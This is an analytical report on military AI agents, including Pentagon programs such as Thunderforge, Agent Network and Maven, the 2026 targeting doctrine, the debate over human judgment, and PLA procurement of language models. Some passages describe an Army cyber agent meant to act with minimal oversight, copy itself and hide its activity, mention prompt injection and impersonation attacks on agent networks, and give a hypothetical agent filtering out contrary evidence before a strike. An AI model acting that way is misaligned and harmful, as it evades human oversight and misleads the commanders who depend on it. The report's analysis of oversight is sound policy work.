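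The tasks that officials mention are mostly ordinary office work, such as filling in travel forms and writing job descriptions. Michael's best example was a report to Congress that would take five hours instead of 200. He said he was talking about "the average employee", not the people fighting in Central Command. He also said specialists still drew up target lists "independent of AI", while AI could help work out the best time to strike. So GenAI.mil shows that a large bureaucracy wants chat assistants, as many companies do, but it provides little evidence about whether commanders want agents to plan operations.

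The number of agents on GenAI.mil is weaker evidence of demand for general-purpose agents than it seems, because their makers customized them for particular tasks. Staff built 100,000 in about two weeks in the spring, and by late June the Department of Defense was claiming hundreds of thousands. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, an official overview (Friar and Payne, 2025), describes agents as systems that carry out complex tasks independently, with minimal human intervention. An assistant with saved instructions for travel forms is closer to one of Drexler's services than to an agent of that kind.

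Much of what works well in military offices seems to be tools built for particular tasks. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, told an industry conference in November that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent cut the time for an incident report during the soccer World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These are his own figures, and he gave no error rates. During the Iran war, technical experts sat beside operators at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, and prototyped dozens of apps (Vincent 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). The command's work is varied, but the command may be happy to handle it with many small tools.

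The Pentagon's Enterprise Agents project is meant to extend its use of AI beyond chat to agents for internal workflows and logistics, and to produce a standard method for deploying them securely. In September Cameron Stanley, whose office the Pentagon has since renamed the Super Intelligence Office, said the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents, so the method was evidently still unsettled. He also feared running out of computing power and wanted models that were "fit for purpose" and the right size for each job, to reduce running costs. The Pentagon may therefore choose narrower tools to save money, even where it has no safety reason to prefer them.

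Army Cyber Command offers clearer evidence of demand for agents that act. It began building a workforce of agents in April 2026, starting with a few roles such as data engineer, and has since designed a team of them to work on operating, defending and attacking networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, decides what the agents may do alone by having people check their work daily, retrain them when necessary and consider giving them more freedom as they improve. For now, all of their work has a human in the loop.

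Eubank's method resembles the way an army comes to trust a junior officer, through a record of supervised work. Such a record could partly replace a full list of tests, which weakens the argument that forces will reject agents because nobody can write that list in advance. The Army also received more than 100 submissions for Project Griffin, which seeks agents that detect and respond to intrusions autonomously. But computer networks are an unusually good place to try agents. The agents work entirely in software and must react faster than people can, and supervisors can check much of their work quickly, whereas it may take months to show that a campaign plan is wrong.

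### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is the Pentagon program that most resembles the port planner. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched it in March 2025 with Scale AI as the main contractor. It combines Scale AI's agents, Anduril's software and Microsoft's language models, according to The Washington Times (2025). Planners at Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to be the first users, and Indo-Pacific Command tried parts of it in a tabletop exercise that June.

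At that stage, the agents mostly critiqued plans. *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by beSpacific, describes several agents that examine a war plan from the viewpoint of different domains and point out weaknesses that the human planners missed. The planned version would also search internal databases and run military simulations.

The contractor, Scale AI, has larger ambitions. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a post on its website, describes agents that run thousands of simulations overnight and "living plans" that repair themselves as the battlefield changes. Tadross and Jonker expect people to move from in the loop to on the loop. They favor teams of specialized agents with different tools and reject a single huge model.

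A team of narrow agents can still amount to a general one. Thunderforge is a set of separate services if an officer assigns each agent its task and reads the result. But if software divides up the commander's goal, assigns the tasks and revises the plan overnight, the system does many kinds of work, sets its own subgoals and runs for hours without approval. It would then be close to the port planner on three of the four questions, although it would still produce plans rather than strikes.

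Results are scarce. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page, says that agents cut planning time by 36 percent and promises results from the two commands. It doesn't explain the comparison or say whether the plans were better. The MA-Bench paper, which Scale AI wrote with a co-author from the company Data Machines, is much more informative because it publishes the data and reports the failures.

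In May 2026, the Pentagon awarded Scale AI a $500 million contract for data analysis and decision support, five times the size of the previous one, according to Gokmen (2026), in *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI*. The contract covers more than planning agents, and its value doesn't show how much any staff relies on Thunderforge.

### Should staffs get smaller?

Jensen and Strohmeyer want smaller staffs with AI agents. They trace the American staff system to Napoleon and consider it too slow for a war in which agents work in milliseconds. Tadross and Jonker complain that an operational plan takes two years to write and is often out of date by the time it is printed. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center argued that armies that adapt slowly lose, and urged the Pentagon to start experimenting aggressively with agents in joint planning.

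The complaint that plans take two years is stronger than the complaint about milliseconds, since a staff planning a campaign doesn't need to match an agent's reaction time. But faster writing may not save most of those two years, because much of a plan consists of agreements among commands, allies and civilian agencies. An agent can draft a proposal for the harbor authority but can't make the authority agree to it.

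The best-supported objection to using language models in staff work is that they make plausible errors. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) noted the models' poor reasoning and pointed to work that values them only as aids to human operators. Models have improved since then, but MA-Bench suggests that many of their remaining failures are omissions, which readers find hard to notice. Cutting a staff from 14 to two also removes 12 people who might have asked about the missing partner governments. Jensen and Strohmeyer would keep experienced officers to check the output, but checking for omissions takes nearly as much knowledge of the documents as writing the analysis.

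Commanders may also find it hard to overrule the software. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief raises the question of what happens to a commander who ignores the AI and then loses. Punishing that commander would teach others to follow the AI blindly. The software can also influence a decision earlier and less visibly. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that AI shapes the choice by filtering the information and options that reach the commander. In the port example, even a commander with full authority over the final order has little left to decide after seeing two plans for the western channel and none for the eastern one.

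The loss of skill is a slower problem, and the argument for it rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Officers learn to judge plans by making them. If agents spend the next ten years writing the estimates, the majors who are supposed to check them in 2036 will have written few of their own. Army recruiting offices already have a mild version of this problem. A chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs, which saves senior recruiters time but may also remove some of the conversations in which junior recruiters learned the job. Annett and Giordano want military schools to teach commanders to recognize when a recommendation conflicts with their intent, but this is difficult to teach to people who have never turned an intent into a plan.

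Planning also prepares the people who do it. Officers who have argued for two days about the western channel know why the barges matter and what to do if half of them sink, and they can use that knowledge when the network is down. If an agent wrote the plan in ten minutes, they may have read it without thinking it through.

This objection applies much less to an agent that criticizes plans. In Thunderforge's early design, the staff made the plan and the system then gave them more to think about. If an agent repaired the plan overnight, officers would have less reason to understand it. Armies could get a lot of the benefit of general models from an agent that only criticizes, but it would reduce the need for staff by less, and needing fewer staff is much of the appeal.

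### A proposal from Brazil

Interest in such systems extends beyond the great powers. In September 2026, six researchers at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology proposed an agent system for the country's army, navy and air force in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026). They say the military AI under discussion in Brazil mostly detects, classifies or tracks things, and they want software to put the results together so that people don't have to.

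In their design, an officer makes a request and a coordinating agent divides it into tasks for specialized agents, each with access to only some of the data and tools. The system would assess threats, keep a picture of the situation up to date, compare possible purchases and suggest countermeasures. It could collect and combine non-sensitive administrative data fairly freely, but in tactical use it could only give alerts and suggestions. A person would have to approve anything that affected weapons or operations, and the system would never carry out an attack by itself.

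Braga and colleagues acknowledge the technical risks, citing research in which agents performed worse as tasks grew longer, and in which attacks on groups of cooperating agents without adequate safeguards succeeded up to 100 percent of the time. An enemy could pose as one agent to deceive another, or hide instructions in a document that an agent reads. They would therefore test a prototype for resistance to attack as well as speed, and measure how often people overruled it and how long approval took.

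There is no prototype yet, and the researchers' proposal doesn't show that the armed forces would buy one. The researchers think a prototype could use existing software and openly available models such as Llama or Mistral, running on Brazilian servers. A country wouldn't need to train its own leading model or get an American company's permission to build a planning agent of this kind.

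## Agent Network and the 2026 US targeting doctrine

The Brazilian design has not been built, but on June 25, 2026, the Pentagon announced a similar system called Agent Network. It uses AI agents for targeting, where commanders want both fast, flexible staff work and firm control over the use of force. The same day, Bloomberg reported that the US military had rewritten its targeting doctrine in April to prepare for AI that starts actions by itself.

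### What Agent Network is

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which also oversees Maven, leads the project with Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command. According to the Department of War, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The aim is to shorten the time between noticing "a critical development" and acting on it. The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

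MeriTalk reporter Lisbeth Perez adds that the agents will recommend courses of action and speed up work that people now coordinate by hand between systems and teams. The first uses will be in military decision-making and "predictive targeting", which presumably means forecasting where targets will appear. The department wants units to get agents from a common network instead of each building their own.

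The two contractors the Pentagon has named are Palantir, which supplies Maven, and Lumbra, a newer company that makes software for coordinating agents. It hasn't said which language models the agents use, but it has several to choose from. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) reports that it reached agreements in May with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks.

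The four questions that separate the drone from the port planner have only partial answers here.

| Question | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| How many kinds of task does it do? | Scanning intelligence, recommending courses of action, preparing targeting options | How many of these a single agent does |
| Who sets its goal? | Commanders make the decisions | Who tells the agents what to look for, and whether they set smaller goals themselves |
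| How long does it run without approval? | The scanning never stops | How many further steps an agent can take before a person responds |
| What can it act on? | It presents options and doesn't strike | Whether it can redirect a drone or satellite, or enter a target in Maven |

The public descriptions suggest that the system consists of many supervised agents with specific tasks, not one general agent. The department calls it an "interoperable network of AI agents", and Perez describes the agents as "mission-focused" and supervised by people. Lumbra's *Nebula* is built for this arrangement. Lumbra promises on its sales page that any model, agent or tool can plug in, with "human oversight on every agent action". If agents scan thousands of reports an hour, a person can hardly approve each step, so "oversight" more likely means that a person can inspect the record and intervene.

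However, a network of bounded agents can behave like a general-purpose agent, as Thunderforge's might. Agent Network is a set of services if officers give each agent a standing question, such as "have any missile launchers left this base?", but it is close to the port planner if they can tell it to "watch for threats to the port" and leave the rest to the software. Long-term memory would bring it closer still. Lumbra's job advertisement *Applied AI Engineer, Core Platform* lists "agentic memory" among the platform's features, but whether Agent Network uses it isn't public.

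Little news has followed the launch. The project's monthly reports go to the deputy secretary and the technology chief, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), but none seems to have become public by early December. Investors expect demand to continue. In November, Wheatley's *Lumbra gets $25M in backing* (2026) reported that Lumbra had raised money to help intelligence agencies deploy reliable agents.

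NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The Pentagon is building Agent Network on Maven, but buying the targeting platform doesn't commit NATO to adding agents.

Supervising the agents may be harder than the announcement implies. An intelligence security official outside the program told Defense One that many Pentagon offices were starting to deploy agents, that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official was enthusiastic about agents in general, which makes the warning more credible.

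### A doctrine for AI that starts actions

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved the latest revision in April 2026 without announcing it. The text is unclassified but not public, so outsiders depend on Bloomberg's account, which NDTV republished.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as human in the loop. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which puts the person on the loop. That description covers software that sends a drone back for a second look at a truck as well as software that fires at the truck, and Bloomberg's account doesn't say whether the chapter distinguishes between them.

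One sentence in the chapter goes further, warning that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast and doesn't authorize any weapon. But it puts the competitive argument for autonomy in the document officers use to plan strikes, where it may influence practice more than it would in a strategy memorandum.

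The same doctrine warns that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon recognizes that it needs clear ethical guidelines, but the doctrine doesn't supply them. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting cautions that automation doesn't replace human thinking. Whatever tools they use, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects, timing and compliance with the law of war.

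Over-reliance will be hard to avoid because AI can take in and analyze intelligence, in the words of one passage, "at a scale and speed far exceeding human capacity". Militaries use AI for this reason, but it also means nobody can recheck all of its work. An officer can examine a few of the reports behind a recommendation or get a second opinion from another program.

AI could also reduce mistakes. The Pentagon expects it to compare data from several platforms to confirm what each shows. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could check a proposed target against public sources such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. The revision came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Bloomberg could not establish whether the new text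 reflects lessons from the Iran war. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came out of a process that took several years.

### "Always in the loop"

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply is consistent with the doctrine if the official meant the present and the chapter is about the future. The official's assurance of human involvement also covers only "critical" decisions. Approving a strike is surely critical, but choosing which of 400 reports a commander sees may not officially count as critical.

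The second half of the reply repeats the Agent Network announcement almost word for word, with "Department AI technologies" in place of "Agent Network". The official seems to have applied a sentence about one program to all of the department's AI, so this half of the reply is weak evidence of a separate policy.

One Army project would be hard to reconcile with such a broad promise. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command project that The Intercept uncovered. The Army wants agents that enter an enemy's network, disable their targets and then erase themselves. According to the project page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". In one scenario shown to companies, an operator loads the agent onto a laptop. The agent then finds other possible targets on the same network and makes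 copies of itself adapted to an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC.

Operators could set triggers for what and where to attack, so a person would still make the first decision. The agent would make many of the later ones and report back as little as possible to avoid detection. Nobody outside the program knows whether a working version exists. The same command said in October that all its agents' work currently has a human in the loop, which can be true of the agents it uses now even if it wants to buy one that works this way.

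### The argument that agents displace judgment

Davidovic (2026), a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that keeping a person at the end of the process isn't enough. She is concerned with language-model agents that do data fusion, combining reports from many sensors and sources into one picture. These agents read a goal, plan steps, use tools, check the results and repeat this until they judge the goal achieved.

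In her example, a commander says that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks which one. Older software could only look for things that someone had programmed or trained it to look for. An agent could search all the video for the color of the hostage's clothes and give a probable answer with its reasons.

Her argument has four premises:

1. Agents are useful for this work because they take initiative and interpret unclear evidence. They also set their own smaller goals and remember what they saw before.
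2. An agent with these abilities makes choices that people used to make, including how much evidence is enough and when to ask a person.
3. The combined picture is one of the main reasons that a force strikes one target and not another.
4. Human judgment is only really present if it forms a meaningful part of the explanation of what happened.

She concludes that armed forces can't maintain "context-appropriate human judgment and control" if they use such agents for data fusion in lethal operations. That standard comes from the current draft text in the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

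Davidovic offers stronger evidence that militaries want AI agents than that the agents work well. She acknowledges that there is no public evidence that a language-model agent is central to Lattice, the Anduril command software she uses as an illustration. The Defense Innovation Unit provided better evidence of demand in January, when it announced a $100 million prize for software to direct uncrewed vehicles. The unit asked for systems that people can command through "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities".

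Such agents might not perform well. Defense One quotes Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token, or fragment of text, it processes. When a task needs more than that, he says, the model will make things up. An agent can avoid part of this problem by passing a calculation to ordinary software, such as a program that works out flight times, but such software is less help in deciding which of two witnesses to believe. Davidovic's argument doesn't depend on how well agents perform, because a force that adopts them for their initiative hands over the choices either way.

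The choices move to the software if the language model decides when to consult someone. Engineers can prevent some of this with fixed rules. For example, an ordinary program could refuse to pass on any target that only one type of sensor has detected, however confident the agent is. Davidovic objects that a language model would still have to interpret such rules. That applies to rules in the model's instructions, but not to a separate program that blocks its output, and she herself recommends controls that no language model interprets. Fixed rules work best on things a program can count, though, and they can't easily detect when the agent has read a report and wrongly judged it irrelevant.

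How much the combined picture determines the target depends on the kind of strike. A bridge that has been on maps for decades needs little interpretation, and a planner may have chosen it years before the war. The decision to strike a truck that has stopped outside a building for ten minutes depends almost entirely on intelligence about the truck and the building. Agents would be most valuable in the second case, where they would also replace the most human judgment.

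**When does human judgment count?** Davidovic calls her standard modest, but her conclusion is stronger than the standard supports. Suppose an agent finds an ammunition depot, and the commander waits until the school next door has closed for the day before attacking. The commander's decision is clearly part of the explanation of what happened. So an agent can judge what is there while a person still judges what the facts justify. But the person's judgment depends on the agent's, because the commander can only wait for the school to close if the agent has mentioned the school.

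The American standard is also looser than Davidovic's. Directive 3000.09 lets commanders exercise judgment in advance, so the Pentagon could follow its own rules and still deploy an agent that fails her test. She considers a similar objection, that people exercise judgment when they develop and test the agent. She replies that an agent that rewrites its plans as circumstances change can end up too far from anything its developers or commanders intended. She doesn't say how far is too far, a question she calls one of the most important in the debate.

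Another objection is that people could monitor the agent in real time. Davidovic thinks only another AI system could follow so many steps quickly enough. The human monitor would then be judging whether the second system works properly, not whether a building is a depot.

### The reply that the commander still decides

The Pentagon implies that an agent that only proposes options leaves the decision with the commander. Palantir says similarly of Maven that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). A commander can refuse every option, ask for another or send a patrol to look. Commanders have also always depended on others to choose what to tell them, because they can't read every intercept themselves. It isn't obvious why filtering by software would remove a commander's judgment if filtering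 by staff doesn't.

Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the crime and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor makes the formal decision to file charges, but the officer's selection of evidence best explains the mistake.

The comparison also shows what changes when software replaces the staff. An investigator can ask the police officer why the video was missing, and a court can punish the officer. A human intelligence section filters the reports using human judgment, though not the commander's, but if an agent filters them, there may be no human judgment at that stage.

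In a hypothetical case, a drone films trucks arriving at a warehouse after dark, and someone in an intercepted call mentions rockets. A three-week-old message from an aid agency lists the building as food storage. The agent classifies the message as out of date, discards it, and offers the commander two ways to destroy a "probable rocket depot". The commander can reject both options but, without the aid agency's message, has no reason to.

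If the screen also showed the strongest evidence against the recommendation, with a link to the original message, the commander could call the aid agency or wait for daylight. The agent has the same abilities and the commander makes the final decision with either screen, but only the second gives the commander enough information to disagree. The reply therefore works only for agents that show the evidence against their own recommendations, and only if the commander has time to look at it. The Pentagon has promised that Agent Network's options will be "clearly presented", but a screen without the opposing evidence could also fit that description.

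Even the better screen depends on the agent to recognize contrary evidence. A person could check whether the agent does so by reading a random sample of the discarded reports.

Davidovic rejects a ban on such agents as unrealistic. She wants governments to stop treating human judgment as the main safeguard where it can't work as one, to develop better tests, and to limit how far a person can be from the outcome. She is more optimistic about narrow systems, and thinks human involvement can meaningfully reduce the risks of target-recognition software on one-way attack drones. If she is right, an agent that never fires anything may be harder to keep under human judgment than a narrow autonomous weapon, because the weapon's operator can usually understand the one thing it is looking for.

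### How much time reviewers have

Maven offers the best clues to how much time people would have to review an agent's recommendations, because it already produces recommendations in large numbers. Its figures measure how much there is to review, but not how long anyone spends reviewing it.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who heads the agency that analyzes satellite images, has claimed that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. The site also reports that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people divided the review of 1,000 recommendations an hour among them, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation.

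Actual operations may leave more time to review each target. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Cameron Stanley, whose office runs Agent Network, said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 342 a day. Twenty reviewers working 12-hour shifts could spend 42 minutes on each target, and the military surely had more than 20 reviewers. Maven's users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, though most of them probably don't review targets. Many of the early targets may also have come from lists that officers prepared before the war. Emil Michael's statement that specialists still drew up target lists without AI suggests the same.

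The pace varied, however. Maven reportedly helped process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and some targets would have moved if officers had waited. An average of 42 minutes could combine a thorough review of a headquarters building with a few seconds for a missile launcher on the road. Commanders most need fast options for moving targets like the launcher, so they are likely to use agents most when people have the least time to check the agents' work.

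The rate at which people overrule recommendations would be useful to know, but it is easy to misread. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject 30, the overrule rate is 3 percent whether they caught 30 errors or rejected 30 correct recommendations and missed every error. A low rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that people have stopped checking its recommendations.

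To tell these apart, testers would have to insert recommendations they know are wrong and count how many the reviewers reject. Even this would only catch errors visible on the screen. In the warehouse case, a reviewer who never saw the aid agency's message would approve the strike whether the review took 72 seconds or 42 minutes. A better test would give one group of officers the agent's options and another the full file, then compare how many in each group decide to strike.

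## China's army: central command and AI planning

The Pentagon's weapons mostly run narrow software, while its headquarters are getting broader tools. This split might come from American habits of command, which leave officers some freedom in carrying out orders. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has different habits. It serves the Communist Party, and *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (Wirth, 2025) finds that the demand for a loyal military permeates its organizational culture. If armed forces want AI mainly for control, the PLA should be less interested in general agents than the Pentagon is.

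### What "intelligentized" warfare means

Chinese leaders divide military modernization into three stages. Mechanization adds advanced machinery, informatization adds networks, information systems and data, and intelligentization adds AI and other emerging technologies to turn the data into faster decisions and more precise strikes. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) links this program to two PLA concepts. "System destruction warfare" means paralyzing an enemy by hitting critical nodes such as command posts, sensors and communication networks. "Multi-domain precision warfare" relies on AI to help find those nodes. For example, the PLA might attack the one relay aircraft that lets a fleet's ships share targets and leave most of the fleet alone. Narrow software can recognize the aircraft in an image, but working out that the fleet depends on it is more like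 the mission analysis a military staff does.

A Chinese government statement, which Probasco and colleagues quote in translation, calls for new AI as "a strong support to command and decision-making" and for use in wargaming and equipment. Intelligentization therefore includes both software that advises a general and a torpedo that homes more accurately, and an official call for it doesn't show which the PLA wants more.

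### Why central control could favor either kind

A general-purpose agent sets many of its own smaller goals, as an officer with initiative does, so a leadership that distrusts initiative in its officers has no obvious reason to welcome such agents. Narrow weapons would suit it better, particularly if one headquarters could direct many of them. A PLA unit asked for a system with this kind of reach, able to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

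But the same leaders also doubt their officers' competence. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argued in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may use AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Recent purges have worsened the shortage of experienced officers. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two senior commanders with substantial operational experience. Only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission, the party body that runs the armed forces, are still filled, by Xi Jinping and a career discipline inspector. By one estimate, barely a fifth of the military's key posts have permanent holders. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) attributes both the purges and the interest in AI to the same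 distrust.

These pressures apply at different levels, so they conflict less than they seem to. A capable AI planner at the top would make Xi less dependent on his generals without giving any captain more freedom, and it would belong to no faction. But the people who chose its data, maintained it and explained its output would gain some of the influence the generals had lost. I think a centralized army has at least as much reason as the US military to want a broad AI planner, but more reason to restrict who can use it.

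### Official positions on human control

Chinese defense leaders have publicly committed to keeping humans in control of weapons, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. That commitment applies to a drone that picks its own targets, but it doesn't clearly apply to software that only writes plans.

The *PLA Daily*, the commission's official newspaper, also discusses AI at headquarters. Its articles say AI may process information and produce and screen options, but the commander must make the final decision because only a person can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. One article from 2018 calls the human the "leading factor" in war. The paper also accepts that commanders may delegate bounded autonomy as long as they can intervene. Because it includes headquarters work, the newspaper's position is broader than US Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapons. Unlike the directive,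 however, an editorial position doesn't require anyone to test a system or get a senior official's approval.

Lim searched more than 145,000 of the paper's articles for terms about AI, command and party control. The number that explicitly assert the commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, mainly because the paper wrote about AI more often. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share asserting the commander's authority stayed fairly steady, at about 5 percent in 2018 and 6 percent in 2025.

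Lim concludes that China's army has never publicly endorsed replacing commanders with AI, though he acknowledges that he can't tell from the newspaper what officers privately believe. The army's public position would also allow a general agent that only recommends plans.

### What the PLA has bought and asked for

Contracts are the strongest public evidence, because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, won by 1,560 organizations. The report comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Probasco and her co-authors work. State-owned companies and research institutions with long ties to the PLA still led among the winners. The awards don't show whether suppliers delivered, and "AI-related" can include data labeling or a specialized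 chip.

Some of the orders probably involve language models. Recorded Future (2025), a company that analyzes security threats, judged that the PLA had "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work. Chinese developers have built tools that reportedly answer questions, write intelligence products, give early warning and make recommendations. These tools cover several steps of an intelligence section's work, but a tool that answers one question at a time is still a service rather than an agent.

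Probasco and colleagues did the largest study, which covers requests rather than orders. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and read a large subset closely. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking things. The PLA wanted software to recognize submarines from sonar, improve torpedo homing and remove background clutter from sensor data, which are all bounded tasks.

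Other requests were much broader. One was to help operational-level commanders with "programmatic planning" in response to major events in China and abroad. Another described a set of cooperating models, built on "large foundation models", that would work with video, images, speech, text and code. Several units wanted software to collect news, social media and business data and predict unrest or political tension. Bidders could meet these requests with anything from a dashboard to something like the port planner.

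Probasco and colleagues didn't calculate what share of requests involved drones, decision support or language models, because many requests were vague and others combined several tasks or techniques. They also largely left out robots and autonomous vehicles, saving them for later work, so the prominence of decision support in their findings doesn't mean that the PLA prefers it to drones. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

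An earlier CSET study found that about 1.9 percent of the public contracts the PLA awarded between April and November 2020 involved AI or autonomy. The priorities then were intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment will need maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles. Language models were not yet good enough for the PLA to ask for what it asks for now.

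### DeepSeek and other language models

By 2025 the PLA was requesting commercial language models by name. The notices below are all requests, and each appears in McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, or in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news agency's account of a US congressional investigation.

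| Date | What the PLA asked for | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models from the Chinese company Zhipu on a military office network | Staff assistant |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range that uses DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | Training, with possible offensive use |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia chips for research with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen on electromagnetic and infrared modeling | Research |
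| August 2025 | DeepSeek for translation, answering questions, writing documents, analyzing flight paths and comparing images | Several services in one product |
| January 2026 | Servers able to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system | Headquarters, details unclear |
| Not given | DeepSeek for commanding a cluster of unmanned vehicles | Orchestration layer |

In the unmanned cluster, a language model could influence many weapons without being installed in any of them. A commander might type an order to search a bay, and the model would turn it into tasks for 20 boats, each running simple navigation software. This would combine narrow autonomy in the boats with a much broader system directing them. The published summary doesn't say whether a person would approve the tasks.

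The number of such notices is uncertain. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens over six months on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters found about a dozen from 2025 that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, and could not verify all the notices Cheung and Lau had seen. Either count is a tiny share of the millions of notices the platform would post in six months. But the PLA presumably keeps its most sensitive purchases off the public platform, so a low count isn't good evidence of low demand.

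A company that wins a contract may not be able to do the work. Shanxi 100 Trust, a firm of 266 people, won some of the PLA's largest contracts for building DeepSeek into military systems. In February 2026 the PLA banned the firm from military contracts for a year for submitting false documents in a bid. Sun (2026), in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, takes the case as a warning against judging military capability by the volume of contracts.

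Some PLA researchers have doubts about DeepSeek's models. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy considered the R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms in the field. They and other defense researchers warned that the V3 model's tactical advice was unstable, such as assigning targets too aggressively, and that tests were too small to support firm conclusions. Supporters at the National University of Defense Technology want to use DeepSeek in electronic warfare to combine radar, satellite and drone data for a commander. Cheung and Lau report that even institutions that favor the technology generally want to keep human oversight.

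Reports of systems in use are rarer and mostly concern narrow tools. Defense Tech Insights' *Parsing the PLA's AI-Driven Drills* (2026) relays reports that the navy first used an AI decision tool operationally in May 2025. The tool helps crews with emergency degaussing, which reduces a ship's magnetic field so that magnetic mines are less likely to detect it. It reportedly made the process about 60 percent more efficient, but the account is secondhand and doesn't explain how efficiency was measured.

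A more ambitious product is the P60, a vehicle that the state-owned arms company Norinco unveiled in February 2025. OODA Loop's *How China could use DeepSeek for an era of war* says the vehicle uses DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometers an hour. The unveiling does not show that the PLA had bought or fielded it. Reuters could not establish whether companies had built all the products it found in Chinese records, according to Calcalist, and China treats the extent of deployment as a state secret.

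### AI commanders in simulations

Chinese researchers have given an AI system full command only in a laboratory. South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes a "virtual commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. The system holds supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. Its designers modeled it on a human commander, including the experience, personality and flaws. It may score high on three of the four questions used here to separate the drone from the port planner, because it does many kinds of task, sets goals for others and can run a whole campaign. But it can act only on simulated forces.

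Copying human flaws suggests that the researchers want a realistic stand-in for a commander in exercises rather than a better replacement for commanders. The project shows that the PLA is willing to study AI command, but is weak evidence that anyone plans to use it in war.

Defense One (2025) describes two systems with more practical aims. War Skull is a wargaming program whose second generation, launched in 2020, changes its strategies to suit different opponents, though its value in real combat is uncertain. "Aiwu LLM+", from a laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University, combines language models with data analysis and a virtual assistant to help plan tasks inside command information systems. It is the Chinese example most similar to the port planner, but it is a university prototype, which doesn't show that any headquarters relies on it.

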